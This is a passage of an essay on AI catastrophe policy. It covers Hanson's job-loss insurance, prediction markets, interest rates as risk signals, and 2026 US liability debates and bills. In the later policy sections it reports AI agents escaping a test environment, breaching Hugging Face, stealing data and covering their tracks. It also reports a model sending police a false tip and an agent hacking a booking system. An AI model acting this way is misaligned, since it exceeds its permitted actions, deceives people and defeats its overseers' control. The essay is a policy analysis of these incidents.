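### Hanson's insurance against losing most jobs

Hanson has proposed a similar contract, "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay workers if automation suddenly replaced most human labour. His example of a trigger is a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years, before a set date.

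The payouts come from ordinary investments, such as index funds of shares, bonds and property around the world. A financial firm would split each holding into two contracts. One becomes the full holding if the event happens by the date, and the other if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the firm takes no risk by splitting the holding, and the two prices should add up to the price of the whole. If traders priced the contracts on a $100 holding as though the event had a 1 per cent chance, the first would cost about $1 and the second about $99.

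Workers would buy the first kind. Investors who thought mass job loss unlikely would buy the second kind at a discount, in effect selling the insurance. If the event happened, workers could sell the holdings to pay their living costs. If it began to look likely, they could also sell their contracts early at a higher price. If it did not happen by a contract's date, that contract would expire worthless, so workers would keep buying new ones with later dates.

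Like a catastrophe bond, this insurance doesn't rely on anyone's promise to find the money later. Nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular loss either, because the trigger is a public statistic, the labor force participation rate. But that rate includes people who are looking for work as well as people who have it. If robots took most jobs and the unemployed kept searching, participation could stay high and the insurance would pay nothing. Hanson's example also wouldn't cover a decline that took twelve years.

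Hanson estimates that insuring one year's wage of $30,000 against a 1 per cent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. Replacing that wage indefinitely would take about $750,000 invested at 4 per cent, and insuring that sum would cost about $7,500 a year. Shares might return far more in an economy run by machines, so a smaller sum could be enough. Hanson would also let workers build up their cover slowly.

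Hanson argues, as he does for foom liability, that people don't have to agree on the odds, since the insurance is cheaper if the event is less likely. Unlike foom liability, the insurance would not make developers more careful, because they would owe nothing. Hanson suggests that technology companies could show their concern by buying it for their employees.

He knew many people who said they were very worried about AI, but he had not persuaded any of them to pursue the idea. He thinks people are slow to insure against dangers that seem remote, and that regulations may prevent firms from selling split assets to workers. Some of his readers saw no need for the insurance because they expected machines that could do every job to make food and other goods very cheap. Others expected voters to make the owners of the machines share their wealth. One asked why the insurance would pay out if those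 owners had taken over the government.

Hanson replied that owners of capital usually want to enforce property rights, and that owning some capital is safer than relying on the goodwill of voters. That may be right about job losses, but nobody would have a reason to buy the same contract against extinction, because nobody would be left to collect after a complete foom.

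## Prediction markets and decision markets on AI risk

Hanson's job-loss insurance pays workers if a stated event happens, and its price indicates how likely buyers and sellers think the event is. In a prediction market, people trade similar contracts mainly to produce that estimate.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes losses above $10 billion before the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 4 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 6 per cent expects to gain 2 cents by buying it, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 per cent expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. A price that settles at 4 cents is therefore roughly an estimate that the chance is 4 per cent. Hanson said on a Cato Institute podcast that knowing which way a price will move is a "money pump", which is why people work hard to find out.

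### Comparing two policies

A decision market ties the bet to a policy. Suppose the exchange offers two contracts that each pay $1 if AI causes a $10 billion loss. One counts only if Congress makes insurance compulsory, and the other only if it doesn't. Once Congress has decided, the exchange refunds all trades in the contract whose condition wasn't met. Someone who buys the first contract risks her money only if insurance becomes compulsory, so she only has to consider how dangerous AI would be in that case. If the first contract trades at 3 cents and the second at 5 cents, traders appear to expect compulsory insurance to cut the chance of such a loss from 5 per cent to 3 per cent.

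A legislator could weigh those two percentage points against the cost of the policy. The two points would be worth $200 million in expected losses if every such disaster cost exactly $10 billion, and $4 billion if the average were $200 billion. The legislator couldn't infer the average from the prices, so the exchange would also need contracts with higher thresholds.

Conditional markets are an old idea. Hanson's *Policy Markets* gives the example of a bet on war that is called off, and the stakes refunded, if Bill Clinton loses the election. The price of that bet estimates the chance of war if he wins. Hanson's lecture slides, *Conditional Markets*, get the same kind of estimate without refunds by splitting a dollar into contracts for every combination of policy and outcome. If traders think there is a 40 per cent chance that Congress will adopt compulsory insurance, a contract that pays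 $1 if it does costs 40 cents. A contract that pays $1 only if Congress adopts it and the specified losses follow might cost 1.2 cents. Dividing 1.2 by 40 gives a 3 per cent chance of those losses if Congress adopts compulsory insurance.

Hanson published the idea in 1999 and soon named its use in government "futarchy". In the full version, elected politicians would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to raise it. Congress could instead treat the prices as advice, which is all the insurance example requires.

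### What prices could add to liability

Under Weil's plan, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe after hearing experts hired by each side. A market price from the day the developer released its model would give the jury an estimate that neither side had paid for and that hindsight had not influenced. The jury needs to know how dangerous one company's model was, so the exchange would need separate contracts for each large developer, not just a contract on AI losses in general.

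An insurer could compare the market price with its own tests, and a regulator could use the price when deciding how much insurance to require. The price would also be a useful check on Trout's surveys, where experts could all earn bonuses despite sharing the same mistake, because traders would lose money on such a mistake when the disaster happened or as time passed without one.

Markets are much less reliable for very small probabilities. In Weil's clinical trial, the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent. Suppose a one-year contract that pays a dollar if that catastrophe happens sells for 0.5 cents, and a trader is sure it is worth 0.2 cents. If she sells the contract, she collects 0.5 cents but has to deposit another 99.5 cents in case she owes the full dollar. Her expected profit is 0.3 cents, about 0.3 per cent of her deposit. The News International's *AI is quietly driving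 US Treasury yields higher* (2026) put the yield on ten-year American government bonds at 5.34 per cent in October. Unless the exchange paid interest on deposits, she would do better to buy the bonds, and the price would stay at more than twice the true probability. Market prices could probably distinguish a 3 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance, but not 0.2 per cent from 0.5 per cent, let alone measure the one-in-a-million chance in Weil's gamble.

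### The Policy Analysis Market

The American government once came close to running such a market. In 2000 Michael Foster of the National Science Foundation persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for research on prediction markets. Hanson joined one of the teams and describes the project in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast the military activity, political instability and economic growth of eight countries every quarter. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries, and how that would affect oil prices.

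The team had hoped to cover the whole world but settled for the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged so much to judge how unstable each country had been. A market on AI losses would have a similar expense, since someone would have to decide whether AI had caused a loss and how large it was.

A sample screen on the project's website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July 2003 two senators accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. One of them, Ron Wyden, called the idea "ridiculous" and "grotesque", according to *A CASE FOR TERROR FUTURES?* (2003). The defence secretary cancelled the whole programme the next morning, about five months before public trading was due to start.

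Hanson calls the accusation false and complains that nobody in Congress checked it first, but the senators had some reason to worry. According to Science News, the website invited the public to propose new topics and suggested terrorist attacks and assassinations as possibilities. DARPA had also described the programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. Hanson argued at the time that ordinary intelligence work involves worse compromises, such as paying unsavoury informants. A market on AI catastrophe would probably cause the same outrage, since some traders would make money if a power grid failed.

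### The law in 2026

Private exchanges have since grown quickly, led by Kalshi and Polymarket, although American states argue that the vast majority of their business is sports betting. Minnesota passed the first state ban, which would have made it a crime to create or run a prediction market, or to help with nearly any activity connected to one (Levy, 2026, *Minnesota's first-in-the-nation law banning prediction markets is halted in federal court*). On 27 July 2026, five days before the ban was due to start, a federal judge blocked it while a lawsuit over it continued.

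The exchanges and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, argue that only the commission may regulate these contracts. Minnesota's attorney general calls them gambling, which states have the power to ban. If the states win, a law as broad as Minnesota's could make it a crime to run a market on AI policy, even a publicly funded one. Federal control might not protect such a market either. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the commission forbid contracts on terrorism, assassination or war that it considers contrary to the public interest, and the commission might put a contract on an AI-run attack in the same category.

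### Does the price show what the policy causes?

The gap between 3 and 5 per cent may not measure the effect of insurance. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional price shows what traders expect if a policy is adopted, which is different from what the policy would cause.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or mild. If it is dangerous, the chance of a $10 billion loss is 8 per cent without compulsory insurance and 4 per cent with it. If it is mild, the chances are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Insurance halves the risk either way. But dangerous AI would cause alarming accidents before Congress voted on insurance, so the chance of Congress making it compulsory is 80 per cent if AI is dangerous and only 20 per cent if it is mild. Traders would know that compulsory insurance probably meant dangerous AI. They would price the contract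 on a loss with compulsory insurance at 3.3 per cent and the one on a loss without it at 2.4 per cent, so insurance would appear to increase the risk.

The bias could also make insurance look better than it is. A Congress that makes insurance compulsory might also be more likely to require safety tests, and those tests could be the real reason for a lower price.

Hanson knew about this problem from the start and calls it decision selection bias. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that it arises when a decision is based on information that came out after traders set their prices. He would open trading to people who know what the decision-makers know, and would announce the timing of a decision shortly before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market could offer "wait" as a third option at each possible date. In the example, the accidents would have revealed that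 AI was dangerous by the final day of trading. Prices on the eve of the vote would then be 4 per cent with insurance and 8 per cent without it, correctly showing that insurance halves the risk.

This works only if traders know as much as Congress does. Members might have heard a secret briefing about a developer's new model, and the public would not easily accept their staff trading on it. Hanson points out that making some decisions at random would also remove the bias. Congress is unlikely to decide on compulsory insurance that way, but a regulator might agree to choose at random which developers get an extra audit.

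Dynomight's best-known example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 per cent chance that it is heads. People bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but coin B is the better bet because if someone finds out that it always lands tails, its price will fall below coin A's and everyone who bet on it will get a refund. Bolton Bailey tested this in a real market where traders learned the truth about coin B a day before the close. By then, they had bid its price far above coin A's.

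Hanson agrees that acting on prices like these would be a mistake, and says that organisers should avoid the sequence that produces them. Avoiding it is easier with coins than with AI, where new information about the danger comes out all the time. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, if people treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among several. Legislators who saw prices of 3 and 5 per cent should therefore ask what else would probably be different if they voted for insurance.

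### Thin trading, manipulation and sabotage

A market price carries little information if few people trade. In an early test for the Policy Analysis Market, a dozen students trading with real money for a few days made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tested a market maker that could handle many linked questions. In laboratory experiments where six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, this method was the most accurate. But the market maker loses money to traders on average, so someone has to subsidise it. The team had budgeted $50,000 for this and had to limit each bet to a few tens of dollars.

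A government could easily afford a larger subsidy. Even $10 million a year would be tiny compared with the hypothetical firm's $3 billion precaution. But a subsidy attracts good information only if traders can get it, and developers hold most of the information about their own models. Hanson would let developers' employees trade, which would give them a reason to reveal bad news through the price. Other traders might stay away, though, for fear of losing to them.

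Developers might also try to manipulate the price. Hanson's team studied manipulation in the laboratory from the beginning because so many people worried about it. The usual answer is that anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives other traders an easy profit. Refunds make that answer much weaker. Suppose a developer wants to avoid compulsory insurance, so it buys the contract that is refunded unless Congress adopts the policy, raising the price from 3 cents to 7. Insurance now looks more dangerous than no insurance, whose contract trades at 5 cents. If Congress believes the prices and votes against the policy, the exchange refunds the developer, which loses only some interest. The traders who correctly sold at 7 cents are also refunded, so they earn nothing.

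*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes similar attacks on markets used to decide on proposals according to their expected effect on the value of a digital token. It concludes that such markets still need human reviewers. If Congress treated the price as one piece of evidence, people would have less reason to manipulate it, but Congress would also have less reason to pay for the market.

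Traders might cause the disaster they had bet on. A criminal planning an AI-run attack on the power grid could buy the contract first. The Policy Analysis Market's betting limit of a few tens of dollars would have made that pointless, but it would also have discouraged expensive research before trading. A modest contract would add little temptation anyway, because the criminal could already bet in the far larger stock market against the companies he meant to attack. Developers, however, could profit from an accident just by being careless. An exchange could let them bet only that no disaster will happen, which would give them another reason to prevent one. But the price would then not reflect any pessimism among the people who know the models best.

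### A bet nobody could collect

A contract on human extinction can't pay its winner. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, assume that investors place no value on money paid after everyone is dead, so such a contract should be nearly worthless however likely extinction is. An alternative is to let traders bet on smaller disasters and extrapolate from the prices. Suppose contracts on AI losses above $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion trade at 3, 0.6 and 0.12 per cent, so that each tenfold increase in losses is a fifth as likely. Five more steps would reach $100 quadrillion, slightly more than Weil's figure for extinction, at a chance of about one in 2.6 million. But the pattern might not hold so far beyond the last contract. The extrapolation would be least reliable for a sudden foom, which might come without any trillion-dollar disaster first.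 Hanson's and Weil's charges for near misses have the same weakness.

### Reading interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested in January 2023 that an existing price, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), might already reflect the chance of extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

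*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper they developed from that post, studies AI that either raises world economic growth above 30 per cent a year or causes human extinction. It starts from a standard result called the Ramsey rule. With a yearly risk of death included, the rule is approximately

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later.
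- *δ* is the yearly chance of death, here from extinction.
- *g* is the expected growth of consumption.
- *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

Suppose *ρ* is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1. If investors expected 2 per cent growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate would be 3 per cent. If they expected 30 per cent growth instead, it would be 31 per cent. If they expected 2 per cent growth and a 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8 per cent.

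Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in January 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either powerful AI was unlikely over that period or markets were badly wrong about it. Their later paper supports the link between real rates and growth with evidence from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys covering 89 countries.

Real interest rates are no longer low. In August 2026 the American government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 per cent, the highest for that term since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). But AI can raise rates without anyone expecting a transformation. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) linked the rise in real rates to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of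 the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expected faster growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits. A real yield just under 3 per cent is also far below what the formula predicts if investors were confident of 30 per cent growth.

Investors may have little reason to correct an interest rate they think is wrong. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who bets on powerful AI arriving soon ties up her money until she is dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. She would do better to spend it now, and one person's spending can't move the interest rate. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, added that no financial analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 per cent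 or 10 per cent. This is a serious problem for using interest rates to measure extinction risk, because markets are usually accurate only when someone can profit from correcting them.

Faster growth might not raise rates either. The economics writer Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argued that AI could make goods so much better that a dollar would buy more happiness in the future than it does today. People would then save more, and rates would fall. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts this as a weakness in the argument from interest rates, but still expects most investors to value an extra dollar less as they get richer, and so considers low rates some evidence against powerful AI arriving soon.

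Caleb Maresca of New York University has modelled AI both raising and lowering interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that expecting powerful AI would raise rates. In his 2026 model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. One reason rates could fall is that the gains might go mainly to shareholders, while the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer.

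Bond yields have moved in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predicted. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, some long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, reports that yields rose around the release of models that anyone could download.

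In a simple version of the theory, the average fall would mean that investors had lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. That outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money no longer mattered. The fall could also mean that investors expected slower growth, or thought AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

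Interest rates would be too imprecise a measure of extinction risk for a jury or an insurer, even if everyone agreed on the theory. Under the Ramsey rule, a yearly extinction risk of one in a thousand adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate. In August 2026 the Treasury briefly moved 30-year yields by almost as much just by announcing that it would buy back more of its long-term bonds. A risk of one in a million, as in Weil's gamble, would add a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

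## The turn to liability in United States policy in 2026

In September 2026, senior figures in and around the Trump administration began to present liability as their alternative to new AI safety rules. Like Hanson and Weil, they wanted developers to answer in court for the harm their systems do. But they relied on existing law, which has few of the special provisions that Hanson, Weil and Trout think a catastrophe requires.

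### From the March framework to the October warning

In March the administration had wanted to limit liability. On 20 March the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommended that Congress set a single national standard to override state laws on AI development (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). States could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but should not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models".

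Under that rule, a state could not make a developer pay after a terrorist used its model to build a bioweapon, which is one of the risks Weil most wants developers to bear. The rule would not obviously protect a developer whose agent attacked a power company on its own, because no third party would have broken the law. Many cases would fall in between. Tran points out that a model's behaviour depends on both its design and what its user does, so a developer could describe a failure of its own safeguards as misuse by a customer. She thinks states might respond by passing only narrow requirements that are easy to defend, such as California's rule requiring a plan for companion chatbot users in crisis.

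The emphasis changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that called on the leading developers to slow down together. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, replied on X the same day. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected in particular to requests for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to act together at their customers' expense, and for an approval process that would supersede product liability. Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

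An approval process doesn't have to replace liability, although it sometimes does in American law. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in Riegel v. Medtronic that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety. A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, it let a patient sue over the warning label on a drug that the same federal agency had approved. Congress could therefore require approval for AI models and state in the law that victims may still sue. That would be close to the combination that Shavell recommended in 1984.

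Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up the argument before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said, including for "what they build and generate". On CNBC six days later, he described a hypothetical laboratory that asked the government to assume its liability after one of its own employees saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction. "And we will not do that," he said. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) traces the figure to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had called the risk low but put it at up to 10 per cent over the next decade. Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach and said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

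Bessent's argument is weakest for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. If extinction is a loss of $80 quadrillion, as Weil estimates, a 10 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of $8 quadrillion, or 80,000 times the hypothetical firm's $100 billion in assets. A developer could still slow down on its own, as Bessent said, but it would then fall behind in the competition for customers that Trout describes.

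Trump went further than either man in rejecting new rules. He wrote on Truth Social that the United States already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 29 September he hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a commitment that he called "morally binding". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the document made every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed controls and audits for companies to adopt. A moral commitment gives victims no new right to sue, but their lawyers might use it as evidence of what reasonable care involves, since the companies helped to define it.

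The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force said that companies had to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and that it would not tolerate delay or "a failure to take responsibility". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the task force did not specify the consequences.

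### What developers had asked for

Bessent accused the laboratories of asking for a "liability shield". In the passage of his essay that caused the dispute, however, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", citing antitrust law. The waiver would protect companies from charges of conspiring against competition, but not from claims by people their models injured.

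Bessent also saw the waiver as a step towards letting a few companies write policy for everyone, according to *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was suspicious of the waiver too. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company did not currently think a waiver was necessary, though it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

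Earlier in the year, however, OpenAI had supported a real liability shield. Wright describes an Illinois bill under which developers would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by their models, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Such a shield removes liability once the harm becomes catastrophic. At $10 million a life, a protected developer would owe $990 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. The invented firm would no longer expect to lose $1 billion a year from its possible trillion-dollar disaster, so it would save nothing by taking the $3 billion precaution.

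Anthropic's most detailed request became public in October, when Politico obtained a draft federal bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds limit the government's power to stop a release and do not concern liability for damages. Safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak.

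Bessent was right that a leading developer had sought protection from liability, but that developer was OpenAI, which made its request in Illinois months before the essay he was answering.

### What existing law offers a victim

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. If this had happened in the United States, that person would first have had to decide whom to sue. The user asked for a place in the class but may never have imagined that the agent would hack anything. The developer built the model but didn't give it the task. Another company might have turned the model into an agent, and yet another might have run it on its computers.

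There is no settled rule for dividing the blame among them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it was still unclear whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks that developers are often in the best position to bear most of the responsibility, with some falling on companies whose choices in hosting or deploying the model contributed to the harm. This uncertainty weakens deterrence, because if each of three companies expects a court to blame the other two, all of them may take too little care.

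Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to prove that the developer was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model, while the industry is still working out what good practice is. Calo nevertheless expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing and controls, much as they have in computer security.

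Victims can sometimes prove negligence without access to the inside of a model. Lior argues that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is easier for a car than for an experimental agent, since everyone knows that a careful driver stops at a red light. If the victims of the invented firm's trillion-dollar disaster had only a one-in-four chance of proving negligence, the firm's expected loss would be $250 million a year instead of $1 billion. The $3 billion precaution would then save the firm only $250 million, even if it removed all liability.

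Product liability, which Sacks relies on, has helped some victims. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the family of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot argued that the chatbot was a defective product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court let the claim proceed because the app could count as a product and the complaint was about its design. Suing over design also helps plaintiffs avoid two defences: American law's strong protection of speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Tran reports that no developer has seriously tested Section 230 in a case about text written by AI. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement, and OpenAI won on ordinary defamation law rather than Section 230. Tran suspects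 that developers don't want to risk a ruling that their models' output isn't speech.

Hacking law is poorly suited to agents that act on their own because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face breach. They escaped a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. A person who did the same could face prosecution, but it is hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

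That is probably too strong a claim about civil law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could both apply to AI. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for its ability to adapt. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, so they seem to think they may have a case. But Ohm also asked Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which suggests he didn't expect judges to adopt it on their own.

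### What the economists would add

Neither Sacks nor Bessent called for strict liability, compulsory insurance or extra damages for near misses in these statements, and existing law provides little of any of them. Product liability is strict in name, but as Weil points out, claims about a design usually require proof that there was a reasonable alternative. No federal law requires frontier developers to prove they could pay for a catastrophe. Courts can award punitive damages, but normally only for malice or recklessness.

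The false police tip shows how much the missing parts matter. If the police had spent $1,000 checking it, they could recover at most $1,000 under existing law, and perhaps nothing. Under Hanson's formula, with *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2, Anthropic would owe about $80 million if a court found that the system was agentic, could do a wide range of tasks and had deceived the police intentionally. Under Weil's plan, the award could be far larger or close to zero, depending on the jury's estimate of the danger. The Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic to remedy any harm, which is much weaker than either charge because the small harm was cheap to remedy.

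Trout would also find an incentive missing before a frontier model's release, because no insurer has to inspect the model and price its risks. The administration's policy leaves the developer to judge those risks until someone gets hurt.

By Hanson's standard of a robust policy, relying on existing law does well if the risk of foom is low, because it costs almost nothing, but badly if the risk is high, because it gives developers little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe.

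The administration has one good argument against regulatory approval from the economists' work. Guerreiro and colleagues favoured approval over liability in 2026 because they assumed developers were more optimistic about the danger than the regulator. In September 2026 the opposite seemed to be true. Amodei wanted to slow down, while the president thought his own judgment was the only guardrail needed. Officials who shared the president's view might approve models that a worried developer would have kept back. Their approval could also protect the developer from lawsuits, if Congress or the courts allowed it. However, this is a reason to doubt approval under a particular government, and it doesn't make damages easier to collect after a disaster.

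### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills to change existing law, and most would go further than the administration. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | Status | When a developer would be liable | Who could bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from 2025 | Defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Individuals, groups of victims, federal and state attorneys general |
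| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Failure to take care to prevent foreseeable harm | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced around 1 October 2026 | Failure to install reasonable safeguards against hacking by an agent | Federal and state attorneys general, and possibly victims |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Harm caused by an agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | People the agent harmed |
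| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, late 2026 | A model's unintended actions against third parties | Presumably those third parties |

The published summaries of these bills describe no insurance requirement, and none of them describes a charge for near misses.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released the CLAIM Act draft on 7 October. CLAIM stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft is the closest of the five to Weil's first proposal. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make suing easier for third parties. The person who lost a place in the fitness class would no longer have to find out how the developer had tested its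 model. But strict liability alone wouldn't persuade the invented firm to buy its $3 billion precaution.

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy took a different approach with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking statute. Hawley announced his plans the day before he chaired the 30 September hearing. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced on 1 October, but LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* still called it a plan a day later.

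*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the bill, describes separate standards for an agent's operator and its developer. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and had failed to install reasonable safeguards. The developer's standard is close to negligence, so a careful company would owe nothing. The bill would still fill the gap that Weil described, since prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company had intended the attack.

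Its criminal penalties could also deter people whom damages can't, as Shavell suggested in 1986. Murphy said that executives might go to prison if their products did damage. An executive at the hypothetical firm would have as much reason to fear prison after a $10 trillion disaster as after a $100 billion one. A system undergoing foom would probably hack something along the way, but if it didn't, the threat of prison would do little to prevent foom. Nobody could be prosecuted after extinction, and executives who sincerely thought their safeguards were good enough would have little reason to worry beforehand.

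At the hearing, Ohm proposed adding a right to sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute, and strict liability where an AI cyberattack caused death or serious physical injury. Purely financial damage would remain under the weaker standard. Hackers can do enormous financial damage without injuring anyone, so Ohm's strict liability rule would not cover some of the most useful near misses.

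Hawley had already sponsored the AI LEAD Act in 2025 with Dick Durbin, a Democrat. The bill would allow individuals as well as attorneys general to sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. It defines a developer to include a company that builds a product for its own use, so it might cover a model that escaped from a laboratory before anyone had bought it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer, a company that uses or operates the system, can ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. Victims may therefore still be able to pursue the deployer if the developer goes bankrupt.

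This resembles Shavell's remedy of making a related party liable, and it has the same weakness. A bank that uses a developer's model may well have the money to pay damages, but it probably has little say in how the developer trains its next model. The bank could, however, choose a safer supplier.

The AI LEAD Act also keeps the product liability test that Weil criticises. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a victim could prove a defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design was available, though the bill also offers other grounds for a claim.

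Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft, the Trump America AI Act, would place a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, a group of Senate negotiators also sought a duty of care, along with a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the override extended to state liability law, victims might lose stronger state claims and be left with a federal standard of reasonable care.

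The SAFE AI Act combines liability with much stronger controls before harm occurs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. For the invented firm, the evaluators might matter more than the liability, because they could discover the $3 billion precaution and the government could then require it. With only the threat of damages, the firm would be better off not taking the precaution.

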